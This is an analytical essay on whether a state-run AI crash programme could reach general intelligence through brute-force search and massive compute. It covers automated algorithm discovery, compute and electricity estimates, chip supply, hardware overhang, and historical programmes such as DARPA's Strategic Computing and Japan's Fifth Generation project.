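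The language model stayed the same, and in the SWE-bench experiment it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training procedure and train a new model, but they did not attempt this because it would take too much computation. The procedure for choosing parent agents was also fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other recent systems can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. Most of this work still concerns the program around the model.

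DeepMind has come closer to automating the design of training. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. Researchers have usually designed these rules by hand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had agents learn to play many games with an adjustable update rule, and adjusted the rule so that the agents earned more reward. Agents trained with the resulting rule learn to predict such things as large rewards that are coming soon.

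*Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of this work, reports that the rule beat earlier hand-designed ones on Atari video games, scoring 13.86 on a scale where a human player scores about 1. The rule also worked on three other sets of games. When DeepMind repeated the search with a more varied set of environments, it found a stronger rule.

This is better evidence for the brute-force argument than AutoML-Zero, because the search found a learning method better than the ones people had designed, and the method improved when the search was larger. But games are convenient for this kind of search because they produce a score automatically, and an agent small enough to learn one quickly takes little compute to train. Testing a rule for training large language models would take much more compute.

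### The cost of a test

All these searches have to test their candidates, and the most reliable way to test an idea about large models is to train one. The table shows how many such tests the crash programme could run if it used all of its 2 × 10^29 FLOP on them, based on the figures given earlier for notable models and GPT-4.

| Model trained in each test | FLOP per test | Tests affordable |
|---|---|---|
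| 185 million parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.8 billion |
| Typical notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 15 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| A hundred times GPT-4's compute | 2 × 10^27 | 100 |

The obvious solution is to test ideas on small models first. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how much this helps. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the code of a language model with 185 million parameters and had it propose changes to the design or training to raise the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests.

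The simple approach, which they call direct evolution, trains every altered model on the full collection of text. Their own method, Population Evolution, runs five searches at once, each on a different sample with 2% or 5% of the text, and promotes a change in stages:

1. A search tries the change on its own sample.
2. If the change helps, the computer tries it on the other four samples, and it must help on at least two.
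3. The computer then trains on two larger samples, each with about 10% of the text, and the change must help on both.
4. Only then does it train a model on all the text.

Results from the first three stages guide later proposals in all five searches. Peng and colleagues did not give GPT-5.5 the results of full training, because a few early successes might have led every search towards similar designs.

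With the same total compute, direct evolution completed 14 rounds per search and Population Evolution completed 100. The best change from Population Evolution raised accuracy by 2.48% relative to the original model, compared with 0.92% for direct evolution. Thirteen changes from Population Evolution met the criteria for success in full training, and none from direct evolution did. In a similar experiment with a model that handles both images and text, Population Evolution reduced the loss by 8.78%, compared with 5.05% for direct evolution. A complete run took thousands of GPU-hours, a small expense for a state.

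So testing in stages works, at least for small models and modest improvements. Thirteen successes in about 500 rounds is also a far better rate than random programs could achieve. But the largest model tested had only 185 million parameters, and nobody knows whether a change that helps at that size will help at a trillion. Small tests can also miss changes that only help large models.

A test that takes little compute can also make a method look better than it is. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues searched for better ways to train coding models by reinforcement learning. The best design improved a larger model's result by 6.64% on the problems used for selection. On 632 other problems, the best designs from the two search methods solved 23.10% and 22.94%, slightly fewer than the 23.26% solved with the unmodified training method. AutoML-Zero had a similar problem. Some of its programs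 set the size of their learning steps by a formula that happened to work on the shrunken pictures but failed on larger ones, and Real and colleagues had to find the faulty lines and correct them by hand.

### What past ideas cost

Many important ideas in AI seem to have needed little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train their open models, basing each estimate on the paper that introduced the innovation. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the crash programme could repeat them five billion times.

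Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed a large computer. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, though only for short experiments.

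Barnett concludes that limits on compute would be unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably would not either. The same evidence is discouraging for a state that hopes to make discoveries by buying more hardware. If eight chips were enough for half of the innovations, a lack of chips cannot have been the main reason other researchers did not make them first.

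Compute will probably matter more in future, for two reasons. First, the figures cover only published experiments, leaving out failures and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale. If a thousand ideas fail for each one that succeeds, and the failures take as much compute to test, the true amount of compute needed is a thousand times higher. Second, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Even then, the crash programme could run 200,000 sets of experiments of that size, which would produce about 200 successes if one idea in a thousand worked.

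### Waiting for hardware

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the feedback from self-improving AI would make progress speed up by itself, without more researchers or more compute. They express the answer in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself if

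a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing methods on the amount of further improvement, b is the effect of AI capability on that improvement, and c is the effect of better methods on AI capability.

In most industries a is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, so that a + bc is 0.8. Doubling the efficiency of the methods would then multiply the absolute improvement per year by only 1.74 (2^0.8). Since the methods would be twice as good, the yearly percentage gain would be about 13% smaller than before.

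Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. This would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use, though the effect has been growing recently. They do not rule out reaching the 15% threshold soon.

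Limited hardware can reduce how much AI speeds up the search for better methods. Even a very capable AI system doing research may have to wait for experiments to finish. If ideas and experiments are close complements, faster thinking adds little once the hardware is fully used. A shortage of compute for the final training run can also delay the benefit of a good method. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so it is hard to tell how fast methods would improve without that growth.

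A state with enormous hardware would be better placed than most developers on this point. It also would not need the feedback to sustain itself, because it could keep buying more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues list human labour as another possible bottleneck, because AI may help with only some parts of research and may lack the judgement, or taste, for the rest.

### How much research AI can take over

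By May 2026 Claude was reportedly writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) takes this figure from an Anthropic essay that described choosing research problems as the remaining bottleneck.

An agent that completes half of its research tasks can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on whether a computer can check the results. With such checks, and if attempts succeed or fail independently, four attempts at a task will produce at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4), so more hardware makes up for unreliable agents. But if a project consists of four such tasks in a row and nobody notices mistakes, it will succeed only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again, so extra attempts help less than the 94%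 figure suggests.

Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on checking in a survey of 1,250 papers. They concluded that AI systems improve themselves most where the check is most reliable. They ranked formal proof-checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. They think people remain necessary mainly for choosing the direction of research, which is only partly a problem of checking because somebody also has to decide which questions are worth testing.

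### What hardware could buy

A programme with a huge computer and a small, ordinary staff could begin with published methods and open models. Its engineers could probably easily automate tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up its software, choosing training text and tuning the design of its networks. Each gain might be small, but they could add up. The programme could also run far more of these searches at once than a company that also has to serve customers.

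The programme's best hope of a major discovery would be another idea that, like the transformer, shows its value in a small experiment. The programme could run billions of such experiments, with a language model proposing candidates. The proposals would draw heavily on existing research, which is a good source of combinations and variations but perhaps a poor one for an idea that breaks with current practice. AutoML-Zero's search relied less on published ideas, but it needed trillions of trials to slightly outperform a simple neural network.

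The programme would do worst with ideas that work only in very large models. It could test a few thousand ideas at GPT-4's scale and perhaps a hundred at the next scale up, so it would have to choose them well. Good researchers are most valuable here, because choosing what to test is the part of research that still depends most on people. If a company built an AI system that could choose well, a state that obtained it could make up for much of its shortage of talent, but the crucial insight would then have come from the company.

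Without such a system, the programme would most likely become a strong follower, able to copy what others published, improve it steadily and run it on a larger scale than they could. To get ahead by search alone, it would need a test that takes little compute and reliably predicts which small systems will become generally intelligent when they grow, and nobody has such a test.

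## How much computing a crash programme could gather

The crash programme's budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is an estimate from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which Epoch AI published in July 2025. The paper estimates the largest training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private AI hardware and spent as heavily as it once did on the Moon landings. A commission that advises Congress had recommended a national AGI project in November 2024. Berg and Ho did not predict that one would happen, but assumed it would have money and political support so they could concentrate on the physical limits.

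### Epoch AI's estimate

At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA spent about 0.8% of American GDP a year, a share that would be $244 billion today. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4%. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on hardware, leaving 20% for other costs | 0.8 × $244 billion | $195 billion |
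| Speed of the chips bought in the first year | $195 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Three years' chips, with 30% more speed per dollar each year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | × 2 | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved at 40% utilisation | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| A run of 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

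The speed per dollar is that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but they are less precise. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because the chip often has to wait for data. The estimate multiplies all the factors together, so using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would halve it.

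Berg and Ho also counted the chips that American buyers were likely to get anyway. They valued the AI hardware already in the country at about $99 billion and projected, from Nvidia's sales, that buyers would add about $230 billion's worth a year. Together this would equal 27 million H100s, which Berg and Ho thought could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at the same 40% utilisation

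27 million × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

The chips would have to run at about 65% of top speed to reach 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 matches the lower result.

The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 400 times the largest publicly known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so at that rate training runs would reach the headline figure in early 2029. Companies publish little about their newest models, so somebody may already have trained one with more compute than Grok 4.

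### The electricity

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts. At that rate the chips would need 34 GW, or 38 GW with an extra 10% for cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho assumed that chips' calculation per watt improves by 40% each year, which cuts the total to about 18.5 GW. They then appear to have multiplied by the 40% utilisation, which gives 7.4 GW.

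The last step is probably a mistake. A chip that achieves 40% of its top speed spends the other 60% of the time moving data and waiting for other chips, and still draws much of its full power. If the chips run near full power throughout, the programme needs about 18.5 GW, two and a half times Berg and Ho's estimate.

Measurements of existing hardware support the higher figure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents required over 10 GW, so 27 million would need more than 18 GW. OpenAI's computers needed more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 29 GW, though a programme buying chips in 2027 would get more efficient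 ones.

The correction matters most if all the chips have to be in one place. Power companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho's alternative was to expand a site already under construction and requisition power from nearby plants. They calculated that to reach 7.4 GW, Abilene would need around 2% of Texas's generating capacity and Homer City about 6% of Pennsylvania's, on top of the power already planned for each site. For 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. A government could perhaps take a tenth of Texas's electricity in an emergency, but people would notice the shortage.

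Building the power plants quickly would be much harder than paying for them. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of gas plants would cost about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, a tenth of one year's spending on chips. But plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. Data centres can be built much faster. xAI built its Colossus site in just over four months, and even sixteen months would have been impressive.

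### Chips, sites and trial runs

Spreading the programme over many sites would ease the power problem. Nobody is planning a single site for 27 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million in mid-2026 and projects 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. Even so, Hyperion would perform only about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and would take more than two years to reach the crash programme's total.

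Training one model at several sites is possible but less efficient, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes, because the chips must keep exchanging data as they adjust the same parameters. A brute-force search tests separate candidates, so its computers wouldn't need to exchange data and the programme could put them wherever there was power. It could also keep searching all year instead of stopping after 100 days, for a total of about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. The extra time is an advantage over a single training run, but it would add fewer than two bits to the length of the longest programs a blind search could cover.

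The supply of chips is harder to get round. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) describes chips and memory as the emerging physical limits on SpaceX's plans, and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has warned that chip production is not growing fast enough. If a government spent $244 billion a year in this market, some of the money would only push up prices. Berg and Ho left out that effect, and they acknowledged that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for a crash programme, could also cut off the supply. Building workers are scarce as well. The Daily Upside's *Bubble Fears Not Spoiling Billion-Dollar AI Buildout Plans in ’26 … Yet* (2026) puts the American construction industry's shortage at about half a million workers.

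A programme also could not start the full-sized run as soon as the chips arrived, because engineers first train smaller models to check whether their methods still work as the scale increases. Berg and Ho mention these trial runs as a possible reason why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected. Going from Grok 4's scale to 2 × 10^29 would take nearly three tenfold steps, or well over a year if each took six months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A state could skip the trials, but it would then risk the whole 100 days on settings that nobody had tried near that scale.

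### Companies already spend more

The big technology companies' spending plans are now well above an Apollo-scale budget, which in 2025 still sounded like something only a government would consider. For 2026, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending and Microsoft $170 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) gives the upper end of Alphabet's plans as $205 billion and of Meta's as $145 billion. Together the four may spend up to $740 billion, three times Berg and Ho's yearly sum. Some of this goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some is spent outside the United States.

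The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) describes a study by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, who expects American spending on the AI build-out to average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That is four and a half times Apollo's peak share. Railway construction averaged 2.2% between 1870 and 1890.

A single company, SpaceX, may spend an Apollo-scale sum in 2027. Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that it will spend nearly $200 billion that year, partly on rockets and a chip factory. SpaceX has since raised its target for computing capacity to 13 GW by the end of 2027. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that this would cost $225 billion or more. The company had 1.4 GW in August 2026, so it may well reach the target late. But if a private company can plan on this scale,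 money alone no longer gives a state an advantage.

This spending has also pushed the number of chips past Berg and Ho's projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which implies roughly 40 million worldwide by the autumn of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. If their share has not changed, they now own about 28 million, slightly more than Berg and Ho expected an American project to have at the end of 2027.

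The hardware for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP roughly exists already, although some of it is abroad or not yet installed. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the five companies will own nearly 90 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. This would triple the computing available to the crash programme but make no practical difference to the searches that fell short by factors of billions, or to a re-run of evolution.

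### What a state could add

Another $244 billion a year of government spending would raise the four companies' total by only a third. A government could gain far more by pooling chips that companies already own. At the end of 2025 the five largest owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents between them, while OpenAI, probably the largest user among the AI developers, had 1.7 million. The leading five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Berg and Ho expected pooling to give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. On the newer figures, the pool would have been about eight times OpenAI's share.

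However, companies already use the chips outside the leading laboratories to select advertisements and videos, run other companies' software and answer questions from the public. Even OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion people. It could have used all its chips for 100 days to train one model with some 20 times Grok 4's compute, but only by shutting down its products and stopping its other research. A state could order a company to do this, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

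Pooling compute may also add less in future, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow by a third more than everyone else each year have about 80% within five years. A state that then took over all the chips would have little more than the two companies already had.

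A government can also require companies to fill its orders first. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, gives the president this power, and according to Berg and Ho, the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar right, known as an AAA priority. When everything is sold out, such an order can help a government get chips that money alone can't buy. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that even $220 billion will not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. But a priority order mostly takes chips from other buyers and does little to increase the number that factories can make. Many of the most advanced factories are also in Taiwan, outside the reach of American law.

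A state's indifference to profit could be a more lasting advantage. The five companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow by $93 billion in 2026, according to The Irish Times, and they rely increasingly on debt and complicated leases. If investors lose patience, the companies will have to cut back, while a state could carry on and perhaps buy hardware cheaply from bankrupt owners. A state could also pay for a search with a 2% chance of success and no product to sell if it failed. This willingness is the most important thing a government adds to the brute-force argument, because companies have better uses for their chips than a search through billions of candidates.

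Governments would start from a weak position. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their share of the world's AI supercomputers had shrunk as companies built larger ones. To gather a large amount of computing power quickly, a state would need companies within its borders that already owned the chips.

### The Chinese case

Few states have such companies, and even China is far behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese programme that pooled all of them could have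 performed about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, little more than OpenAI could have done alone.

China's share is about 11% when Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures it by electrical power instead of speed, because Chinese-made chips use more electricity for the same work. The telecommunications company Huawei has a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. To match 27 million H100s, China would need more than 330 copies of Horinger, which would need 57 gigawatts of power and cost about $2.1 trillion.

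It could not buy that many Chinese chips at any price in the near future. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about half a percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts it at about 4%, on assumptions generous to Huawei. Either output would be too small for a programme on the American scale.

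American export policy could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese factories could. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Buying 3 million of Nvidia's H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100 and have more memory, would more than double that. The Council calculates that sales of this size in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

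### Hardware overhang

A large pool of chips could be used to search for a general intelligence or train one. It would also be a hardware overhang, because it could run copies of a powerful AI as soon as somebody developed the software.

Suppose the programme had 27 million H100-equivalents when its researchers found a method for building a mind that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of the range of estimates for the brain. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough for 21 million such minds. Across the full range of estimates, the number would be between about 200,000 and 2 billion. These figures are probably too high, because memory and the links between chips tend to limit finished models more than they limit training. But even a tenth of the middle figure would be a workforce of two million, and it could start within days. A developer who found the same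 method without the hardware would have to spend years buying chips.

New models would also take much less time to train. If the method needed only as much compute as a human brain uses during childhood, about 10^24 FLOP, the pool could do that much arithmetic in under a minute. Training would take longer, because later steps depend on earlier ones, but the programme could try thousands of versions at once.

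Some people concluded that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, because if the best AI always needs a sizable part of the world's computers, nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies, and society has time to adapt. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* attributes this argument to OpenAI's Sam Altman, among others, and remarks that Altman then hurried to build far more hardware.

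The same essay gives two reasons to expect sudden progress even without idle computers. First, if training takes more hardware than running the finished system, all the training hardware becomes free when training ends. The crash programme would certainly meet this condition. Second, an AI that at first needs an enormous computer might soon find better algorithms and chip designs, and the same computer could then run a thousand AIs, each faster than the first. There seems to be plenty of room for such gains. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the programme's 18.5 GW would match the power use of 185 million people's bodies.

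The usual reply is that methods and hardware advance together, so no large stock of unused potential, or overhang, builds up. A commenter on the blog of the research group AI Impacts observes that many technologies never develop an overhang because research on the technology itself is the bottleneck. The commenter thinks AI may be different because its bottleneck could be compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if work on the most advanced AI pauses.

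The history of AI mostly supports the reply. Algorithms for chess and language models improved over many years, and companies with busy data centres adopted each improvement as it came. Even the transformer's full value became clear only as developers scaled it up.

A crash programme would multiply the hardware available to one project in a year or two, while methods improved at their ordinary pace. A new idea whose benefit grows with scale could then have its full effect at once instead of over several years. The programme could avoid much of the surprise by training a larger model every few months, so that its staff saw new abilities appear one after another. Blind search offers no such sequence, so if the computers spent years rejecting candidates and then found one that worked, the programme could go from having no capable system to running millions of copies within days.

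## What state and military programmes have done

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the American military's riskier research, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year attempt to build machine intelligence according to a plan. Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the cost at $1,000,417,775.68, the total in DARPA's own accounts. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, and Roland and Shiman never got complete access to the agency's files. A former DARPA manager estimated that about as much secret money had left the programme's budget as had entered it, so the public total is probably close to the true cost.

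### A pyramid and three demonstrators

Strategic Computing began from the belief that slow computers were the main obstacle to progress in AI, which is close to the first premise of the brute-force argument. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes how this belief arose. The AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s could cope with small artificial worlds, such as a table with wooden blocks on it, but not with anything as complicated as a freight yard. DARPA hoped to remove the obstacle with machines that ran many processors in parallel and were thousands of times faster than anything available. Unlike a pure brute-force programme, Strategic Computing also funded new AI software to run on them.

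Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Chip-making and other shared services formed the base. Above them came new chips, then parallel computers, then software that could see, understand speech and reason, with machine intelligence at the top. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers generously and find out what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought the programme would win support only if it promised the armed services something they could use. Congress also insisted on concrete objectives and milestones. The plan published in October 1983 therefore tied the research to three military demonstrators.

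| Demonstrator | Purpose | AI it needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Drive itself | Vision, expert systems | Cancelled, though related research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's Associate | Advise a pilot in flight | Speech recognition, expert systems | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Battle Management | Help naval commanders plan | Natural language, speech recognition, expert systems | Two working systems for the navy |

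Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. All three demonstrators needed them, and DARPA hoped to develop a single general-purpose version.

Some of the research did well. Speech recognition and natural-language software met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and both found military and commercial users. DART, a planning program, helped with American logistics in the Gulf War of 1991, and by some accounts that alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. MOSIS, another part of the programme, made chips to order so that university researchers could test their own designs. DARPA also helped convince a sceptical industry that computers with very many processors could work, although one of its favoured manufacturers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

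### Why machine intelligence did not follow

Researchers never built the general-purpose expert system. They had programs that could follow chains of rules and others that could reason with uncertain information, but they could not combine these abilities in a single system that worked on any subject. Vision research was equally disappointing, because the hardware could handle millions of data points but no program could reliably turn them into a coherent picture. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, saw that a vision system built for driving could not be adapted for factory work.

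Cooper had thought of the programme as similar to Apollo. The Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts that had to work together, but engineers already had those parts or knew roughly how to make them. In Strategic Computing, each layer of the pyramid depended on inventions in the layer below. Roland and Shiman conclude that nobody can plan the connections between components that don't exist yet. When expert systems and vision fell behind, the land vehicle had to go without them, regardless of progress in chip design.

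Unstable management added to the programme's problems. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a scheme on it, none of which lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had written the 1983 plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. Congress then cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million, and a law to reduce the federal deficit brought further cuts. By the end of the decade Stephen Squires, who ran the hardware research, had settled on a goal that engineers could measure, a computer capable of a trillion operations a second. The programme ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked for an account of what had happened to machine intelligence.

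Salisbury concludes that more computing power had not solved the problem. That is right about the methods of the time, but the programme's computing power was tiny by present standards. The original plan called for machines that ran ten billion instructions a second, about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the brain given earlier. Even Squires's computer, at a trillion operations a second, would have needed about fifteen months to repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper. The programme is good evidence that better hardware could not overcome the limits of expert systems, but very weak evidence about how much it could help a method that improves with scale.

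The programme did come close to such a method. Neural networks were fashionable again in the late 1980s and influenced its work, but interest in them faded before the programme ended. They would have suited the new parallel machines much better than expert systems did, since most AI software of the time had to take its steps in order. Those machines were too slow to show what very large networks can do. The programme may therefore have missed the best use for its own hardware, just as a developer with a small computer can overlook an innovation whose benefit depends on scale.

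Strategic Computing's budget was also modest. Its billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, would fund an Apollo-scale crash programme for about four days. The programme shows that a state can spend steadily for ten years under military direction without getting the invention it wants. We can't tell from it what a hundred times the money would have done, though it is hard to see how more money would have helped Kahn's successors decide which of their research fields to abandon.

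### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Congress funded Strategic Computing partly out of fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for AI that cost more than $400 million. Machine translation was one of its main attractions. The ministry based the project on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and paid for parallel machines designed to do this very quickly.

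The machines built by Japan's Fifth Generation project worked, but few people used them, and in 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japanese computer research, but judge that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during it. Some veterans of Strategic Computing thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong direction before the Americans responded.

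Japan's project had steadier management and a clearer technical idea than DARPA's, but it failed in a similar way. Both governments backed hand-written rules or logic when these were the respectable choice, and built hardware for them. Two cases are too few to prove that states choose badly, and private investors also lost a good deal of money on expert systems in the same decade. But the investors could move on when the fashion changed, whereas the Japanese ministry had committed to one approach for ten years.

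### The 2024 proposals

A state that wants AGI can act as a builder, a buyer or an owner. A builder sets the technical goals and pays for the research, as DARPA did. A buyer pays to use systems that companies have also developed for other customers. An owner holds shares in the companies, which may give it a say in what they do. The brute-force argument depends on the state acting as a builder, since companies are unlikely to pay for a brute-force search.

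The idea of the state building AI itself came back in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. One of them, *The Project*, forecasts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this account, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

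Aschenbrenner expects the change to come suddenly. In February 2020 hardly anyone in power took COVID seriously, and within weeks Congress had approved spending of more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project started more slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks that a few alarming demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, could prompt a similarly sudden government response.

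A more official proposal followed in November from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to report on the security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The first of the commission's 32 recommendations, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a priority. It asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies as well, according to the discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

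Both proposals would have the government supply money and protection for methods that were already working, so neither involves much brute-force search. Aschenbrenner compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the commission wanted to pay the companies that already had the chips and the researchers. Either project would be more likely to succeed than a blind search, but the result would be less of a surprise, since people could judge roughly how far the methods had come from the companies' own products.

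### Why a state might not build

Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the project is inevitable depends on AGI being more like the atomic bomb than like electricity. Tank and missile factories run on electricity, but governments did not have to take over the whole electrical industry to protect their military secrets. Militaries buy steel, engines and computers from ordinary suppliers and guard the last few steps of turning them into a bomber or a submarine. If AGI turns out to be a general-purpose input of this kind, a military can buy the same model everyone else uses and keep secret only the data, tools and plans it adds.

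The state controls more of the supply chain for nuclear weapons than for most other military technologies. An opinion article in Mint points out that the American government started the bomb project, ran all of it and understood the science. Private companies brought AI to its present state, and it now has over a billion users and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors.

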